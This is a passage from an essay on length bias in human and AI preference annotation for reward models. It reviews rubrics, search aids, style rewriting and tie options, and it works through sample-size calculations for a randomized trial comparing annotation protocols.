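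Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A lead of d points implies an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a tie counts as half a win. The table applies this formula to a short correct answer competing with a long one with about three minor factual errors, such as wrong numbers.

| Judge | Short correct answer's expected score, overall verdict | Expected score, accuracy only |
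|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 41% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 72% |

The separate question reversed GPT-4's preference but not the crowdworkers', who still favored the long answer when judging only accuracy. The interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict but gave them no help with checking facts. Their overall impression may also have influenced their accuracy rating, as seems to have happened in the study by Hosking and colleagues. The experts were close to evenly split both times, but they judged far fewer pairs.

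Separate ratings can also shift the preference for length to another question. On helpfulness, the experts' ratings imply that a long correct answer would score 79% against a short correct one. This preference may be fair, since 100 words can say more than 50. But if a developer averages the accuracy and helpfulness ratings into one label, length will affect that label again.

A fixed order of priority avoids the averaging. The instructions in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) put correctness first and use length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Annotators also saw a reference answer, which would settle the flag example, but most prompts that still need human judges have no such answer. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, describes a looser order. Annotators score each response from 1 to 5, can mark common failures,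 and then choose between the two. But an annotator who gives the longer response a higher score has already chosen it before the comparison.

Annotators could instead mark the exact words that are wrong. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators do this for translations from English to Japanese. Showing three translations side by side instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average gap between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17 on a 100-point scale. But the translators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so they may have been reading less closely. They could also check each translation against the original text, while an annotator judging a chatbot's claims about history has no original to check against.

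### Rubrics and fact lists

A rubric can keep filler from raising a response's score by listing what the response has to contain. Dietz's *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a prototype tool for writing such lists. An expert writes short pieces of information, called nuggets, and marks each as essential, desirable or something to avoid. A language model then checks which of them each response contains. For the flag question, the list might have one essential item, 15 February 1965, and one item to avoid, any other date. The long response would fail and get no credit for mentioning the leaf's eleven points.

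The model in Dietz's tool can reword an expert's nugget but can't suggest one, because people who see a machine's proposal first tend to approve it. But the expert reads some responses before writing nuggets, since few people can list everything important from memory. A long response could therefore shape the list used to judge it. Someone who has just read about the parliamentary debate may decide that a good answer should mention it. Experts could avoid this by writing the list before reading any responses, though they would probably leave more out.

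In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators judged 100 pairs. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model, which is not far above guessing. This suggests that annotators will follow a bad rubric, but it doesn't show that good rubrics help, because the comparison had no condition without a rubric.

The criteria given to annotators can also reintroduce length bias. The rubric in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gave priority to completeness and quality of reasoning, and human assessors tended to prefer the longer response (a correlation of 0.36). The paper acknowledges that verbosity may have contributed. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), AI judges using rubrics generally became less accurate when the worse response was longer or had more formatting. Comparing alternative responses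 while writing the rubric made the drop smaller. In *ResearchQA* (2025), rubrics written for each question modestly narrowed the gap between the best AI judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with one another, from 12.7 points to 9.6.

### Search results and AI critiques

Annotators often miss factual errors because they don't look anything up, so a tool that searches for them might help more than asking them another question. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using sentences from Gemini's responses. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant judged 60.5% of these correctly, while crowdworkers without help judged 69.3% correctly.

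Nine other groups of crowdworkers saw different parts of the assistant's output. Only search results with selected quotations clearly raised accuracy, to 73.3%. This help did not lower accuracy when the assistant's hidden verdict was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Groups that also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did better when the assistant was right but significantly worse when it was wrong. Two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, made no clear difference.

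The evidence for the four-point gain is weaker than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because nine kinds of help were tested. If none of them worked, the chance that at least one would do that well by luck is roughly 19%. Later, when the crowdworkers had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, the search results and quotations no longer helped. Showing them the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

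Visible sources can sway judgments even when they don't support the claims. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, using the same kind of regression as Chatbot Arena. Users favored responses with more citations (a weight of 0.209) and longer responses (0.334). In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so users seem to have rewarded citations without opening them. These are correlations, and the citations came from the responses, not from an annotation tool, but annotators who see links beside a claim could also reward them without opening them.

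Unlike a list of sources, a written critique also gives the annotator a judgment of them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people followed wrong AI advice no more often when it came with an explanation pointing to specific evidence than when it came without an explanation. The paper warns that selective quotation could still be highly persuasive.

Critiques can also make annotators agree for the wrong reason. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four raters are weak evidence, but a developer who checks quality by measuring agreement would have counted the closer ratings as an improvement. The AI also gave its own critique an 8 and found no faults in it.

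If the assisting model prefers long answers, as many AI judges do, its critiques could pass that preference on to every annotator who reads them, and a majority vote wouldn't remove it. Some annotators would also resist it less than others, since Beck and colleagues found that people who think well of AI correct it less. Raw search results are safer because annotators still have to judge the answers themselves.

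### Matching length and style

If both responses are equally long, annotators can't choose by length. The length term b(L_A − L_B) in the earlier formula for the gap between two scores becomes zero, so the labels reflect only content.

For the same reason, the labels contain no information about b. The reward model may keep whatever preference for length it already had, as seems to have happened with bold text in the study by Zhang and colleagues. During training the policy can write longer responses, and the reward model has learned nothing about when extra length is useful. Developers who match lengths therefore still need some pairs in which length varies and content doesn't.

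*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) is less strict. It keeps pairs of unequal length but balances how often the longer response wins in the training sample, and it adds a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues link other balancing methods to more failures on prompts that need a long answer, and this method has the same weakness.

Developers could also have a language model rewrite both responses in one style before annotators see them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested this approach on AI judges, using DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite pairs of responses in a humorous style to see whether the judges would stop favoring their own writing. That bias fell from 8.4% to 5.9% in a small judge and from 2.0% to 1.2% in a large one, so style explained some of the bias but apparently not all of it.

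With rewriting, people also judge text the policy didn't write. GPT-4o corrected typos unasked, and a rewriter might similarly correct 1967 to 1965 in a response about Canadian history. The annotator would then approve a response whose original was wrong. Rewriting also removes differences in tone, so if one response was curt and the other kind, a label based on the rewritten versions can't teach the reward model to prefer the kind one.

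### A "no difference" option

When two responses are equally good, an annotator who has to choose may fall back on length. Many people decline to choose if they can. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, 20% of comparisons ended with no preference. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30% to 40% of votes in three Chatbot Arena datasets were draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but they hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were. A draw therefore seems to depend more on whether both models could answer the question than on whether the models are equally good.

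Studies of AI judges give reasons both for and against forcing a choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average. It still picked winners when it compared them directly, but its choice often changed when it was asked again. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), however, looked at 3,662 pairs that a judge had scored as ties although one response was better by the study's reference standard. When the judge had to compare the two directly, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time, which suggests that it can detect a difference between some responses it scores as ties.

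Allowing ties doesn't remove length bias, and it can make the bias worse if developers discard the ties. Suppose 100 annotators compare a response with a padded copy. Twenty prefer the copy because it is longer, and 80 see no difference. If the 80 have to choose and split evenly, the copy wins 60 to 40. If they can declare a tie, the copy wins 20 to 0, and a developer who drops the ties is left with a unanimous preference for padding. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side, as *Command A* does when it calculates win rates, gives 60 to 40 again.

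Annotators can also use the tie option to avoid work. Someone who doesn't know when Canada adopted its flag could call two responses equal even though one is wrong. The protocol in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* has one button for ties and another for pairs where both responses are bad or the comparison is impossible to judge. A separate "I can't tell" button would also show developers which pairs to send to a specialist.

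Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, replaced the forced choice between responses with sliders for how much an annotator supports and opposes each one, and treated the remainder as hesitation. Agreement was 0.79 with the sliders and 0.67 with the forced choice. These figures aren't comparable, because the study used a separate agreement formula for the sliders which, as printed, can't give a result below 0.5 however much annotators disagree. Each group also had only five annotators.

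### A trial of a new protocol

A developer could test whether a new protocol reduces length bias by randomly assigning each annotator to it or to the current one. Under the new protocol, annotators might list the facts a good answer needs before seeing the responses, get search results without an AI verdict, and rate accuracy before choosing a response. The developer should randomize by annotator rather than by response pair, because someone who has learned to check facts may keep doing so under the old protocol.

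Both groups judge the same ordinary pairs, with three kinds of planted pairs mixed in:

- **Padded pairs** contain a response and a longer copy with nothing useful added. Bharadwaj and colleagues produced such copies by telling a language model to lengthen a response and change nothing else. Someone should read the copies and remove any that gained a useful detail.
- **Wrong-answer pairs** contain a long wrong answer and a short right one, as in the flag example.
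- **Useful-length pairs** contain a longer answer that is better, such as one that warns a person on blood thinners about ibuprofen.

The planted pairs should cover several types of question, since Miroyan and colleagues found that length had less than half its usual weight on factual lookups. Both groups also need the same answer options, because the shares choosing the padded copy aren't comparable if only one group can call a tie.

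This table of invented results shows why all three kinds of pairs are necessary:

| | Chose the padded copy | Chose the long wrong answer | Chose the longer, better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current protocol | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| New protocol, annotators judge content better | 50% | 35% | 80% |
| New protocol, annotators only give length less weight | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| New protocol, annotators check facts but still like length | 60% | 35% | 80% |

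The third row subtracts 0.41 from the score gap in every pair. On the padded pairs alone, it would look as good as the second row. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy might be content with the fourth row, although it shows no change in the preference for padding.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% on the padded pairs, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, each group needs

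$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5\right]}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

independent judgments. A slightly different version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target. Detecting the fall from 75% to 67% on useful-length pairs takes about 460. The smaller fall in the proposed test of guidelines, from 55% to 50%, needs about 1,560.

A pilot can show which of these cases is more likely. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. To have a 90% chance of detecting that a single rate differs from 50% by δ, Lee gives the rule n ≈ 2.63/δ², so a rate of 60% would need about 263 judgments. Comparing two protocols takes more judgments per protocol because both rates are uncertain. The pilot gives only a rough estimate, since a result of 60% from 50 judgments is compatible with a true rate from 46%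 to 74%.

These numbers assume that every judgment is independent, which is false if one annotator gives many. Ten judgments from someone who loves long answers are worth less than one judgment each from ten people. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where m is the number of padded pairs each annotator judges and ρ measures how much annotators differ from one another. If they all have the same chance of choosing the copy, ρ is 0. If each annotator always chooses the same way, it is 1. A value of 0.1 means that individual rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that value, each group would need:

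| Padded pairs per annotator | Multiplier | Judgments | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 546 | 110 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 741 | 75 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 1,911 | 48 |

Ten pairs of each kind per annotator is a reasonable compromise. About 90 annotators per group would then be enough for the useful-length pairs too, for a total of 5,400 planted judgments. The trial needs at least 39 annotators per group, however many pairs each one judges, so a developer with a team of 20 can't run it properly by giving them more pairs.

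The analysis also has to account for repeated judgments by the same annotator. The simplest way is to calculate how often each annotator chose the padded copy and compare the average of those rates between the groups, so that each annotator counts once. A mixed-effects logistic regression can give each annotator and each pair a separate baseline. Jain and colleagues used this type of model, and they kept fast workers from dominating the results by counting only the first 28 or 42 ratings from each participant. If all 741 judgments concerned the same ten padded pairs, the result might not hold for other prompts, so it would be better to plant a hundred different pairs and show each annotator ten of them.
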